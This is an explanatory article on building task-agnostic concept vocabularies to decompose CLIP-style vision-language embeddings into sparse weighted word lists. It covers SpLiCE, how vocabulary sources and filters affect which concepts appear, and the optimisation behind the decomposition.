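# Task-agnostic concept vocabularies for explaining vision-language models, and how dataset choice affects the concepts that appear

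## What a vision-language embedding is and what it means to explain one

A vision-language embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model uses to represent an image or a piece of text, so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar lists. The best-known model of this type is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. People use these embeddings to search photo collections, sort images into classes and clean up large datasets. People can't tell what the numbers mean by reading them. One way to explain an embedding is to rewrite it as a short weighted list of words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, did this for photographs of curly-coated retrievers, a breed of dog, and got "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The words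 came from a fixed list that nobody had written specifically for dogs or for any other set of labels. How well one such list can serve very different collections of images is still an open question.

### Training two encoders to agree

CLIP is a dual-encoder model. Its image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder is a second network that turns a phrase into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The vectors have 512 dimensions in the version of CLIP that Bhalla and colleagues used in their main experiments, and 1,024 in *Clipstral* (2026), an open model from the French company Mistral.

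To compare two vectors, these models use cosine similarity, which *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) writes in the usual way as the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For v = (3, 4) and t = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Doubling v to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 0.96, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

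Training starts from a large batch of images with their captions. The model embeds all of them, scales every vector to length one and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. For image i, the share of the total score that falls on its own caption is

exp(γ vᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ vᵢ·tⱼ)

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and γ is a learned number that controls how sharply the model separates near misses from matches. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this share, averaged over the batch, together with the same quantity computed from each caption's side. Lowering the loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Clipstral's batches hold about 150,000 pairs, from a pool of some 7.6 billion.

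*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the competition between captions with a separate yes-or-no question for every combination of image and caption. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, the answer is "yes" for 1,000 combinations and "no" for 999,000. The SigLIP models use this loss. Both this loss and the one it replaced assume that each image's caption is unrelated to every other image in the batch. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect, and it fails if, for example, a batch contains two photographs of beagles.

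The loss uses only dot products between embeddings, and these stay the same if all the image and text vectors are rotated together. So nothing in the loss gives a single coordinate, such as the 37th number of an embedding, a meaning of its own. If there is meaning to find, it should be in directions, and the text encoder gives a direction for any word.

### Classifying without training on the classes

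The same geometry can be used to classify images. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {}", and the model embeds the resulting sentences and the image. The predicted class is the one whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. OpenAI's *CLIP* gives the example of sorting pictures of pets by testing which of two captions, one naming a dog and the other a cat, fits each picture better. The method always returns one of the given names, so it would label even a photograph of a toaster as a dog or a cat.

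Zero-shot classification works well on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Clipstral* reports accuracies of 85.2% for Meta's PE-Core-G, 84.0% for Google's SigLIP2-g and 82.3% for Clipstral itself, taking each model's best result across several image sizes and cropping methods. The main SpLiCE experiments used a much older and smaller encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

Chat models that accept images answer in sentences, and explaining why a model wrote a given sentence is a separate problem from explaining an embedding. However, developers also convert chat-type models into embedders that use a single network for both images and text. These embedders are good at retrieval but trail the best dual encoders at classification. For example, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B reaches 75.9% on ImageNet in the same comparison. The concept methods discussed below were developed around dual encoders.

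### Concepts, vocabulary, dictionary, sparsity

Bhalla and colleagues define a concept as a unit of meaning that one or two words can express, such as "coffee", "silver" or "birthday party". The concept vocabulary is the list of words and phrases that an explanation may use, and theirs has 15,000 entries. The concept dictionary is the matrix whose columns are the text encoder's embeddings of those entries, so here it has 512 rows and 15,000 columns. Each column is called an atom. In other dictionaries, the atoms are directions learned from data, often by a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs embeddings from a few active units. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) points out that someone must then interpret each learned direction from the inputs that activate it, whereas the atoms in a dictionary made from words already have names.

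A decomposition writes the embedding z as a weighted sum of atoms:

z ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

SpLiCE allows no negative weights and keeps most weights at zero. Sparsity, or l0, is the number of concepts with nonzero weights, so a sparser explanation has a lower sparsity number.

A decomposition is informative only if it closely approximates the embedding with few words. If negative weights were allowed, almost any 512 atoms could rebuild any 512-number embedding exactly, so irrelevant words would work as well as relevant ones. Sparsity also makes the explanation easier to read. Bhalla and colleagues recommend roughly 10 to 30 concepts, citing earlier findings that people follow explanations best when they contain fewer than 32 concepts, and that people describing an object name up to about 20 properties.

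Such a list primarily explains the embedding, which is why *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) classes SpLiCE as an interpretation method rather than a classifier. If the encoder has mistaken a wolf for a husky, a good decomposition should contain "husky". The list also helps explain predictions. Ignoring some rescaling, the similarity between the image and a class sentence t is approximately w₁(c₁·t) + w₂(c₂·t) + …, so each concept contributes a specific amount to each class's score. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) addresses predictions directly, using a learned projection that maps images and class names into the same concept space, where they can be compared concept by concept.

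### Lists written for a task and lists written for none

Most work on named concepts has had a narrower aim. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a set of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone, so a user can inspect the scores and correct any that are wrong. According to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), early models needed datasets in which people had annotated every attribute, which is expensive, while more recent ones get their concepts by prompting a large language model with the class names and asking it to describe the classes.

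Such a list is task-specific, so different classes require a new list. For a fixed task, a specific list is often preferable. In an example from Tapli and colleagues, a hematologist sorting blood cells would rather have a few dozen terms for cell shape than 15,000 words from all subjects.

A description of a class does not necessarily describe its pictures. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) objects that lists from experts and language models usually ignore the training images and what the encoder can distinguish. Its own method finds candidate concepts in the data with a sparse autoencoder, but then has a language model score them, with instructions to favour concepts that discriminate between classes and to mark down shortcuts such as background features. This scoring is sensible for building a classifier, but it can discard the most interesting concepts when the goal is to find out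 what an embedding contains. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed ImageNet's pictures of monarch butterflies, "lilac flowers" came up repeatedly, a concept that a list written to describe the butterfly would be unlikely to include. On inspection, nearly half of the validation images did have purple flowers in them.

A task-agnostic vocabulary is one chosen without reference to the classes or labels of the dataset under study. The reasons for using one are partly practical, since many image collections have no labels and therefore no class names to give to a language model. CLIP's developers also trained it for no particular task, and someone examining an embedding may not know how it will later be used. A shared vocabulary also makes it possible to compare datasets. If the concepts for a set of faces came from one list and those for a set of street scenes came from another, any difference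 between the results could be due to the lists rather than the images.

Some vocabularies are more general than others, though. One of the vocabularies tested in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) is a list GPT-5.4 produced when asked for every concept likely to appear in videos of human activities. The list doesn't depend on a particular set of classes, but it is specific to that kind of video. Bhalla and colleagues are also cautious, writing that their decomposition works independently of individual datasets "(in principle)".

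### Five datasets with different kinds of label

They tested it on five image collections, whose labels differ enough to strain a vocabulary in different places.

CIFAR-100 has the simplest labels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 100 classes in 20 groups, such as fish, trees, household furniture and people. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, so most fine detail is lost before they reach the encoder. Every class name is one or two words long, and nearly all are everyday terms (bed, tiger, bicycle, woman), so a general vocabulary probably contains most of them.

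MIT States labels each image with an adjective and a noun, such as "cooked fish" or "mossy branch". In *Discovering States and Transformations in Image Collections*, Isola, Lim and Adelson chose 115 adjectives and 249 nouns, and paired each noun with the adjectives that often accompany it in web text, nine on average. They then collected up to 50 image search results for each of 2,550 of these phrases. *Basis Vector Metric* (Oprea and Powers, 2025) reports about 53,000 images in total but only 225 nouns. Crowd workers removed pictures that did not show the noun, but they checked the adjective only for a subset. Adjectives such as "mossy", which are the reason to use this dataset, are therefore less reliable labels than nouns such as "branch".

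MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. Every photograph shows a face, so the word "face" can't distinguish one from another, and a vocabulary needs terms for small differences. Bhalla and colleagues used two of the attributes, gender and glasses, to test whether they could delete one concept and leave the other intact.

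Lin, Maire and colleagues, in *Microsoft COCO*, describe the images in MS-COCO as complex everyday scenes with common objects in their natural context. The COCO project page lists 330,000 images, more than 200,000 of them labelled, with 80 object categories and five captions per image. A picture of a kitchen with a dog and a bicycle in it has no single correct class. The captions are more useful here because they record which words people chose for the same picture.

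The most common version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, counted 398 animal classes, of which 269 are wild animals, 127 are domestic breeds and two are extinct. Many of these names, such as "American Staffordshire terrier" and "red-breasted merganser", are too long or too rare for a vocabulary of common one- and two-word phrases. With the help of ecologists, Luccioni and Rolnick also found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in the validation set have the wrong label, and that 11.9% of the wildlife classes overlap with another class. Some images labelled "crane" show egrets, so a decomposition that correctly gives "egret" for one of them will be scored as wrong in an accuracy test.

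### Coverage, naming and generality

These datasets can help to settle three things, which are easy to run together.

One question is whether the vocabulary covers the content of the embeddings. If it has no word for a merganser, no choice of weights can add one, and the best available answer will be something like "duck". Researchers can test coverage by rebuilding the embedding from the chosen concepts and measuring how close it comes to the original, or how often it leads to the same prediction.

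Another question is whether the concepts fit the image. A rebuilt embedding can be close to the original, and a classifier that uses it can be accurate, even when the listed words describe nothing in the picture. This can happen because concept scores may carry information about the class that the concepts' meanings do not account for, a problem known as leakage. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly. Human captions, or the judgments of people who look at the images, are better evidence.

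Another question is whether a vocabulary that does well on both counts also does well on data that played no part in its design. This is harder to test than it looks, because a dataset can influence the design even if nobody uses its labels. For example, before decomposing an image embedding from any dataset, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average embedding of MS-COCO's training images.

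## Choosing the vocabulary's source, filters and size

A decomposition can only contain concepts that are in the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues wanted theirs to cover all the concepts CLIP could have learned. No complete list of these exists, so they started with the words and phrases most common in text accompanying images on the web, then cut that list down in four steps.

### How SpLiCE gets from captions to 15,000 concepts

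The vocabulary comes from the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. Bhalla and colleagues write that they chose it because most versions of CLIP train on it. The encoder has therefore had many examples from which to learn the link between a frequent caption word and images. Choosing words by frequency also mostly avoids relying on experts or language models to curate the list. If CLIP has picked up a bias from its captions, the list probably includes the words needed to express it.

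Web captions are an odd sample of language, though. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average embedding of MS-COCO's images, they got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which reflect photo-sharing sites more than the contents of the photographs. OpenAI's original CLIP also predates LAION-400M, so the dataset's captions are only a proxy for that model's training data, which OpenAI has not released.

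The first filter removes unsafe ("NSFW") samples. It drops whole captions rather than individual words, so a word survives if it is common enough in the remaining captions. "Bra" and "swimwear" survived, and both are among the ten most common concepts in CIFAR-100's "woman" class. A word that occurs mainly in explicit captions loses most of its count and probably drops off the list.

The second filter removes near-duplicates, so that no two concepts have a cosine similarity above 0.9 (their embeddings must be at least 26 degrees apart). If "sofa" and "couch" both stayed, either would reconstruct a picture of a living room about equally well. Tiny differences would then determine which one was chosen, and a count of concepts over a whole dataset would split one piece of furniture into two entries. But the filter also discards fine distinctions. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in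 *From Weights to Concepts*, object that it removes the difference between "cherry red" and "scarlet red", which forces a decomposition to use a more generic word or combine several less relevant ones.

The threshold is also crude, because the text encoder can place words close together even when their meanings differ. Bhalla and colleagues measured 71 pairs of opposites from MIT States and found an average similarity of 0.72, with a spread of 0.11. Some opposites may therefore come close to 0.9, where pruning would delete one of the two. When they subtracted the average concept embedding from every concept, the average similarity of the same pairs fell to 0.14. A threshold of 0.9 should therefore remove far fewer words if the builder applies it after this centring step. The order of deletion also affects how many concepts remain. If A and C are both too similar to B but not to each other,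 deleting B leaves two concepts, while deleting A and C leaves only one.

The third cut applies to phrases. If the phrase "a b" has the embedding c_ab and its words have the embeddings c_a and c_b, the phrase goes when

cos(c_ab, (c_a + c_b)/2) > 0.9

A two-word phrase that means roughly the sum of its parts adds little, since a decomposition can use the two words separately. "Hot dog" should stay, because its meaning is not a mixture of "hot" and "dog". The rule seems lenient in practice, since the final vocabulary includes "black dog" and "lilac flowers", whose meanings are roughly the sum of their parts.

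Bhalla and colleagues then keep the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent phrases from what is left. They don't explain these numbers. Separate quotas guarantee that the vocabulary includes phrases. A single ranking would not, because no phrase can be more frequent than the words in it. This last cut removes the names of rare things and anything longer than two words. Lists of short phrases can also contain fragments of longer names. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* reports "casio g", probably the start of "Casio G-Shock", as a leading concept for ImageNet's digital watches, digital clocks and even oscilloscopes.

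Much redundancy remains after these steps. The same paper clustered the LAION vocabulary by text embedding and found 120 groups with a median size of about 110 entries. One group of 83 entries includes "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry".

### Dictionaries, knowledge graphs and language models

Other researchers have taken their words from elsewhere, and the sizes of their lists differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

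The simplest alternative is to choose the vocabulary without using images. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) uses the 20,000 most common English words, after removing class names and related words.

At the other extreme, *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida et al., 2025) starts from every noun phrase that a parser found in four sets of image captions (Flickr30K, CC3M, CC12M and YFCC15M), about 20 million in all. Removing phrases that were too long or too similar to others left 5.12 million. Comparing every pair of the 20 million phrases would take about 200 trillion comparisons, so the similarity filter checked each phrase only against its 64 nearest neighbours.

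Gentile and colleagues use ConceptNet 5.5, a graph of general knowledge. They compare it with three smaller lists: the English lexical database WordNet, the SpLiCE vocabulary, and 3,498 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for TextSpan, an earlier method.

Language models tend to write shorter lists. GPT-3 produced about 4,000 concepts from ImageNet's class names, and GPT-5.4's list for videos of human activity has 414 concepts.

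| Source | Entries | Typical entry | Language | Who chose the words | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent LAION terms (SpLiCE) | 15,000 | One or two words | English | Caption writers, by frequency | Rare terms, longer names, close synonyms |
| Frequent English words | 20,000 | One word | English | Writers in general, by frequency | Phrases, rare species |
| Noun phrases from captions | 5.12 million | Short phrase | Mainly English | Caption writers, through a parser | Verbs and adjectives on their own |
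| WordNet | 153,000 | Dictionary term | English | Lexicographers | Brands, recent words, photographic slang |
| ConceptNet 5.5 | 1.35 million | Word or phrase | Many | Volunteers and existing databases | Few, but many odd entries |
| TextSpan | 3,498 | Image description | English | ChatGPT | Specific attributes |
| GPT-3, from class names | About 4,000 | Short phrase | English | Language model | Whatever the class names don't suggest |
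| GPT-5.4, without class names | 414 | Word or short phrase | English | Language model | Anything outside human activities |

Some of these gaps matter more for particular datasets. A parser that collects noun phrases will keep "mossy branch" but not "mossy", so it is an awkward source for MIT States, where the adjective is half of the label. WordNet has the opposite problem with ImageNet, whose class names came from WordNet, so the vocabulary contains the class labels unless someone removes them. Gentile and colleagues count ConceptNet's many languages as an advantage, but CLIP's training captions are mostly English, and the encoder may embed non-English words poorly.

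### What happens to performance when the list changes

Bhalla and colleagues built a second vocabulary from MS-COCO's captions in the same way as the first, and compared the two on CIFAR-100. With 10,000 words each, the vocabularies had almost identical zero-shot accuracy and rebuilt the embeddings almost equally well. With 5,000 words, the rebuilt embeddings were just as close to the originals, but accuracy was lower. This is encouraging, but CIFAR-100 has everyday class names, so two general vocabularies can easily perform similarly on it. A dataset with less common classes, such as mergansers, would be a harder test of a vocabulary drawn from captions of kitchens and street scenes.

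Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes on ImageNet, using CLIP ViT-B/32, which reaches 61.88% without any concepts. They also used a different model, SigLIP, to measure how similar each image was to its ten highest-weighted concepts.

| Concept source | Entries | Accuracy (%) | Similarity of concepts to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, from class names | 4,000 | 59.18 | 0.541 |
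| Flickr30K | 45,000 | 61.52 | 0.554 |
| CC3M | 186,000 | 62.38 | 0.590 |
| CC12M | 2.58 million | 62.42 | 0.624 |
| YFCC15M | 2.20 million | 62.45 | 0.638 |
| All four caption sets | 5.12 million | 62.70 | 0.650 |

Accuracy hardly changes above 186,000 phrases. The gain from CC3M to the full list is 0.32 points, but the same paper elsewhere reports 62.68% for CC3M, which would nearly eliminate the gain. The similarity score keeps rising, but YFCC15M scores higher than CC12M with fewer phrases, so the score depends on more than vocabulary size.

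I would not read too much into the score, since a list 27 times as long is more likely to contain a phrase close to any given image, and that phrase may do little more than paraphrase the class name. The benefit of size also depends on the subject. Going from Flickr30K's phrases to the full list raised accuracy from 46.70% to 51.75% on a dataset of birds, but only from 85.46% to 85.95% on pets.

Lists written by language models do worse in several of these comparisons. On CIFAR-100, Bhalla and colleagues replaced their vocabulary with one that a language model had written for earlier methods, and accuracy and reconstruction fell significantly. Sammani and colleagues found that their 20,000 common words beat language-model lists on ImageNet by 2.3 to 2.9 points across four classifiers. They attribute the difference to spurious and hallucinated associations in the generated lists. That may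 be right, but such lists are usually shorter too, and neither comparison separates the effect of word quality from the effect of list length.

Gentile and colleagues found that ConceptNet gave closer reconstructions than WordNet, SpLiCE's list or TextSpan's, with all three methods they used for selecting concepts and at every length they tried from 5 to 50 concepts. However, they were reconstructing directions in the weights of CLIP's attention heads (parts of the image encoder), so the ranking may not hold for image embeddings. ConceptNet's size, 1.35 million entries, also makes close reconstructions easier to achieve, and a close reconstruction can still look strange. For one direction, their method returned "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Each entry conveys the idea of "two" but also brings in something irrelevant.

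### How far can pruning go?

A threshold on pairs of words catches near-synonyms. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* tried a more drastic kind of pruning, which also removes words that a combination of other words can replace. It starts from the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of the concept matrix, which measure how much the concepts spread out along a series of perpendicular directions. It then finds the smallest k for which

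(s₁² + … + sₖ²) / (s₁² + s₂² + …) ≥ τ

where τ is the share of the total spread to preserve. Finally, it picks k words one at a time, always taking the word that the ones already chosen account for least.

The starting list had 2,139 verbs and nouns from captions of first-person videos. Filtering with τ = 0.9 left 343 of them, and τ = 0.5 left 79. The paper then used the concept weights to predict people's judgments of how similar two videos are. The rank correlation with those judgments was 0.563 for the full list, 0.514 for the 343 words and 0.421 for the 79.

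The shortest list loses a quarter of the correlation, so the paper's conclusion that a vocabulary can shrink heavily without significant loss seems too generous. I think the problem is that this kind of pruning measures redundancy in the embedding geometry rather than in meaning. A weighted sum of other words' embeddings may come close to the embedding of "scrub", but a person would still use the word "scrub".

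For images, the paper compared the 15,000-entry LAION vocabulary with 18,490 concepts mined from captions that a captioning model wrote for ImageNet pictures. Its method, GRACE, learns from a training set how to turn embeddings into concept weights. The two vocabularies gave similar accuracy on ImageNet (48.04% for the ImageNet captions and 47.36% for LAION) and on pictures of food (62.67% and 61.60%). The gap was much larger on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower (32.14% and 25.11%), but almost disappeared when GRACE also used captions during training (28.82% and 28.57%). The paper describes its method as robust to the choice of vocabulary, which is fair for most of its tests, but the flower results suggest that an average over datasets can hide cases where the vocabulary matters.

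### Should the list include unsafe words?

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest screening the source for offensive vocabulary with a toxicity filter, because a biased phrase in the captions may appear as an explanation. Gentile and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, because CLIP has learned about nudity and violence whether or not the vocabulary mentions them, and researchers need words for these concepts to find and suppress them.

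Their own attempt at suppression had modest results. They used a language model to pick out the directions whose concepts looked unsafe, then removed or reversed those directions to try to make unsafe queries retrieve safe content. The success rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries, while Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%.

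Still, the objection doesn't depend on how well the editing works. If the vocabulary has no words for violence, a violent picture will get a list of harmless words, and someone auditing a dataset could be reassured by that list. A tool for the public might reasonably hide some words, but it could mask them on the screen after the decomposition, which would leave the complete list available to auditors.

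### Equal accuracy, different explanations

Zero-shot classification depends only on the rebuilt embedding, so any two lists of words that add up to roughly the same vector will give the same prediction. Results like those on CIFAR-100 therefore don't show that two vocabularies are interchangeable.

Bhalla and colleagues give "lemon" as a more compact way to express "yellow" and "fruit". If the embeddings add up as this example suggests, a model will classify a picture of a lemon correctly with either a vocabulary that contains "lemon" or one that has only "yellow" and "fruit". The two explanations will share no words, and the one that uses "yellow" and "fruit" would also fit a banana.

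Accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show whether two vocabularies lead to correct predictions on the same images. If each is right on 60% of the images, both could be right on as few as 20% of them.

In the video experiments, GRACE had to find the clip that matched a sentence among five candidates from different videos. It was right 82.08% of the time with the full list of 2,139 words, 81.35% with an official taxonomy of 700 and 80.28% with GPT-5.4's list of 414. The correlations with human similarity judgments were further apart, at 0.563, 0.510 and 0.523 respectively. The taxonomy had the lowest correlation although it is longer than GPT-5.4's list, perhaps because it merges words such as "brush", "dust", "mop" and "scrub" into "clean". Such merging does little harm when the task is to find a clip, but more when it is to describe what people are doing.

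To find out whether two vocabularies explain images in the same way, a researcher would have to decompose the same images with both and compare the resulting concepts, counting close synonyms as matches. Bhalla and colleagues compared LAION and MS-COCO words only on accuracy and reconstruction.

### Words with more than one sense

A vocabulary is a list of strings, and a string can have several meanings. Sammani and colleagues found that their method linked the class "drake", a male duck, to "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric", because the text encoder associated the word more strongly with the musician. For "african grey", a parrot, the top concepts included "tanzania", "ethiopian", "purple" and "blue", apparently because the encoder responded to "african" and "grey" separately. Their text encoder is MiniLM, a language model that was not trained on images, but they report that the problem also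 occurs in CLIP-based models.

They note that "duck" was still among the top concepts for the drake, and that the problem was much less severe with a concept list tailored to ImageNet. They also estimate that the wrong associations contribute only about 0.01% of the prediction score. I don't find that figure very reassuring, because with some 20,000 words contributing, the average share of a single word is only about 0.005%, so the correct words may not contribute much either. And a user who reads only the top of the list will see "Rihanna" however small its contribution is.

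Readers can misinterpret a concept even when it correctly describes the images. For ImageNet's "face powder" class, SpLiCE's fifth most common concept was "benefit". Bhalla and colleagues looked at the images and found the name of Benefit, a cosmetics brand, in them. Without the pictures, most people would take the word for an error or an advertising phrase.

Phrases can reduce ambiguity. For example, "construction crane" is less ambiguous than "crane". This is one argument for keeping some phrases that the averaging rule would discard. A source such as WordNet lists the senses of a word separately, but every sense of "crane" has the same embedding unless the builder also gives the text encoder something that distinguishes them, such as a short definition.

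### What a builder should record

The source is not entirely clear even for SpLiCE, the best-documented of these vocabularies. Bhalla and colleagues name LAION-400M when they describe its construction, but the much larger LAION-5B when they discuss its limitations. Later papers also differ. Gentile and colleagues cite LAION-400M for the SpLiCE list, while *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* cites LAION-5B for its LAION vocabulary.

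A builder should name the exact corpus and its date. A list of common words from 2016 can't include "covid", even if a newer encoder represents the word well. The builder should also record the filters in the order they were applied, and whether the safety filter removed captions or words. For each similarity threshold, the builder should name the text encoder that computed the embeddings, since another encoder would prune different words from the same corpus, and state whether the embeddings were centred at that point and which member of a similar pair was kept. The final size should be given separately for words and phrases. The best safeguard is to publish the finished list, ideally with the words that each filter removed, so that someone who gets "red" as an explanation can check whether "scarlet red" was available.

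## Writing an embedding as a short list of weighted concepts

SpLiCE needs no training once the vocabulary is fixed. For each image, it solves an optimisation problem to find a list of weighted words. Ideally, Bhalla and colleagues want the fewest concepts that rebuild the embedding to within a chosen cosine similarity. Searching for that list directly is infeasible, because there are about 10³⁵ ways to pick ten concepts from 15,000. They therefore solve an easier problem that penalises the total weight of the concepts instead of their number. This problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

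### The procedure

1. Embed every vocabulary entry with the text encoder. Subtract the average of these embeddings from each one, then scale each result to length one. These vectors are the columns of the dictionary C.
2. Embed the image. Subtract the average embedding of MS-COCO's training images, μ, and scale the result to length one. Call it z.
3. Find the non-negative weights w that minimise

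‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

4. To get an embedding back, scale Cw to length one, add μ and scale the sum to length one again.

The first term in step 3 is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the target. The second term penalizes ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights, and λ sets the penalty per unit of weight. A higher λ gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues chose λ to get between 5 and 20 concepts per image, which required a value of about 0.2 to 0.3 on most datasets. Step 4 is necessary only if the rebuilt embedding will be used for something else, such as zero-shot classification.

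### Why both averages have to go

Although training pulls matching images and captions together, their embeddings stay crowded into two cones that don't overlap, a separation researchers call the modality gap. In MS-COCO, the average similarity was around 0.3 between two images or two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption.

The gap is a problem because sums of words with non-negative weights can't leave the words' own cone. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* uses the term "concept cone" for the set of all vectors that such sums can reach. Suppose that each of k words has similarity a to an image and similarity ρ to each of the other words. If the words have equal weights, the similarity of their sum to the image is

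ka / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

With a = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, twenty words reach 0.35, and no number of words can exceed 0.37, because each added word mostly contributes more of what all words have in common. With ρ = 0, twenty words would reach 0.89. This second figure is optimistic, since words that fit the same picture usually have related meanings, but it shows how much the common component limits the result.

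Subtracting the averages removes this component from both sides, so the average similarity becomes zero among images, among captions and between the two. When Bhalla and colleagues skipped this step, accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions all got worse.

Centring also changes what a weight means. A positive weight on "dog" means that the image is more dog-like than the average MS-COCO photograph. Adding words to the vocabulary shifts the text average, and changing the photographs shifts the image average, which can affect which concepts appear. Gentile and colleagues centre in the same way but take their image average from CC12M.

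### A dog on a beach

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and the vocabulary has two words, "dog" at (1, 0) and "beach" at (0, 1). After centring, a photograph has the embedding z = (0.8, 0.6). The two word vectors are perpendicular, so each weight can be found separately by subtracting λ from the matching coordinate of z and replacing any negative result with zero.

With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.7 for "dog" and 0.5 for "beach". The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in each coordinate, so the squared error is 0.02. The penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.24, for a total of 0.26. Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 would reconstruct the embedding exactly, but the total would be 0.28, all from the penalty.

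| λ | "dog" | "beach" | Cosine with z | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.995 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.949 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 1 |

"Beach" drops out at λ = 0.6 and "dog" at λ = 0.8. Below λ = 0.6, the penalty keeps both concepts but distorts their proportions. The embedding contains "dog" and "beach" in a ratio of 4 to 3, but at λ = 0.5 their weights have a ratio of 3 to 1, which makes the beach look like a minor detail. Refitting the weights of the selected concepts without the penalty makes them comparable within an image, and in this example it restores 0.8 and 0.6.

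The atoms in a real dictionary overlap, so their weights depend on one another, but a similar rule holds. Every concept on the final list has a dot product of exactly λ with the unexplained remainder z − Cw, and every concept left off has a dot product of at most λ. A concept may therefore be left off even though it describes something in the picture, because it adds too little to what the listed concepts already cover.

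The penalty also makes the reconstruction too short. Cw has length 0.86 at λ = 0.1 and 0.32 at λ = 0.5. If it is still that short in step 4, the image average dominates the rebuilt embedding, and different images end up with similar embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues mention scaling Cw first when they describe the method, but their formula for the rebuilt embedding omits the scaling.

Adding the average back also makes reconstructions look better. If two images typically have a similarity of 0.3, the average has a length of about 0.55, and even a reconstruction that gets everything else wrong will have a cosine of about 0.26 with the original. Scores computed before this step are therefore not comparable with scores computed after it.

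### Setting the penalty in scikit-learn

Bhalla and colleagues solved the problem with the Lasso function in scikit-learn, a Python library. It minimises a differently scaled objective:

(1/2n)‖Cw − z‖² + α‖w‖₁

Here n is the number of rows in C, which is 512 for the paper's main model. Multiplying through by 2n shows that α = λ/n, so λ = 0.2 corresponds to α ≈ 0.0004. Entering 0.2 as α sets λ to about 102 and produces an empty list, because no two vectors of length one have a dot product above 1. The published range of 0.2 to 0.3 must therefore be on the scale of the formula in step 3, although it is unclear whether the range refers to λ or 2λ.

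By default, the function also fits a constant term and allows negative weights. The dog-and-beach example is a convenient test. It has two rows, so α = 0.05 should return weights of 0.7 and 0.5.

### Why the weights can't be negative

Most concepts have no opposite for a negative weight to represent. A weight of −0.3 on "night" might reasonably mean "day", but Bhalla and colleagues ask what the negative of "tiger" would be.

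They also found that the embeddings of opposites don't point in opposite directions, which would give a cosine similarity close to −1. Even after centring, the 71 antonym pairs mentioned earlier have a slightly positive average similarity, with a spread of 0.22, so some pairs probably fall below zero, but hardly any can be near −1. Subtracting "hot" therefore does not produce "cold", and a vocabulary needs both words. Putting "not" in front of a concept barely changed its embedding. The similarity between a concept and its negation was 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after.

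In a further test, they allowed negative weights and compared the concepts with the words in MS-COCO's human captions. Reconstruction improved slightly, but the concepts matched the captions less well. This comparison is somewhat unfair to negative weights, because it counted every concept with a nonzero weight regardless of sign. A negative weight on "beach" would lower the score even if it correctly indicated that the picture does not show a beach, since people rarely write captions about what is missing.

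After centring, a negative weight can also naturally be read as meaning that the image has less of something than the average photograph. An empty landscape, for example, might get a negative weight on "people". SpLiCE can express this only through words such as "deserted".

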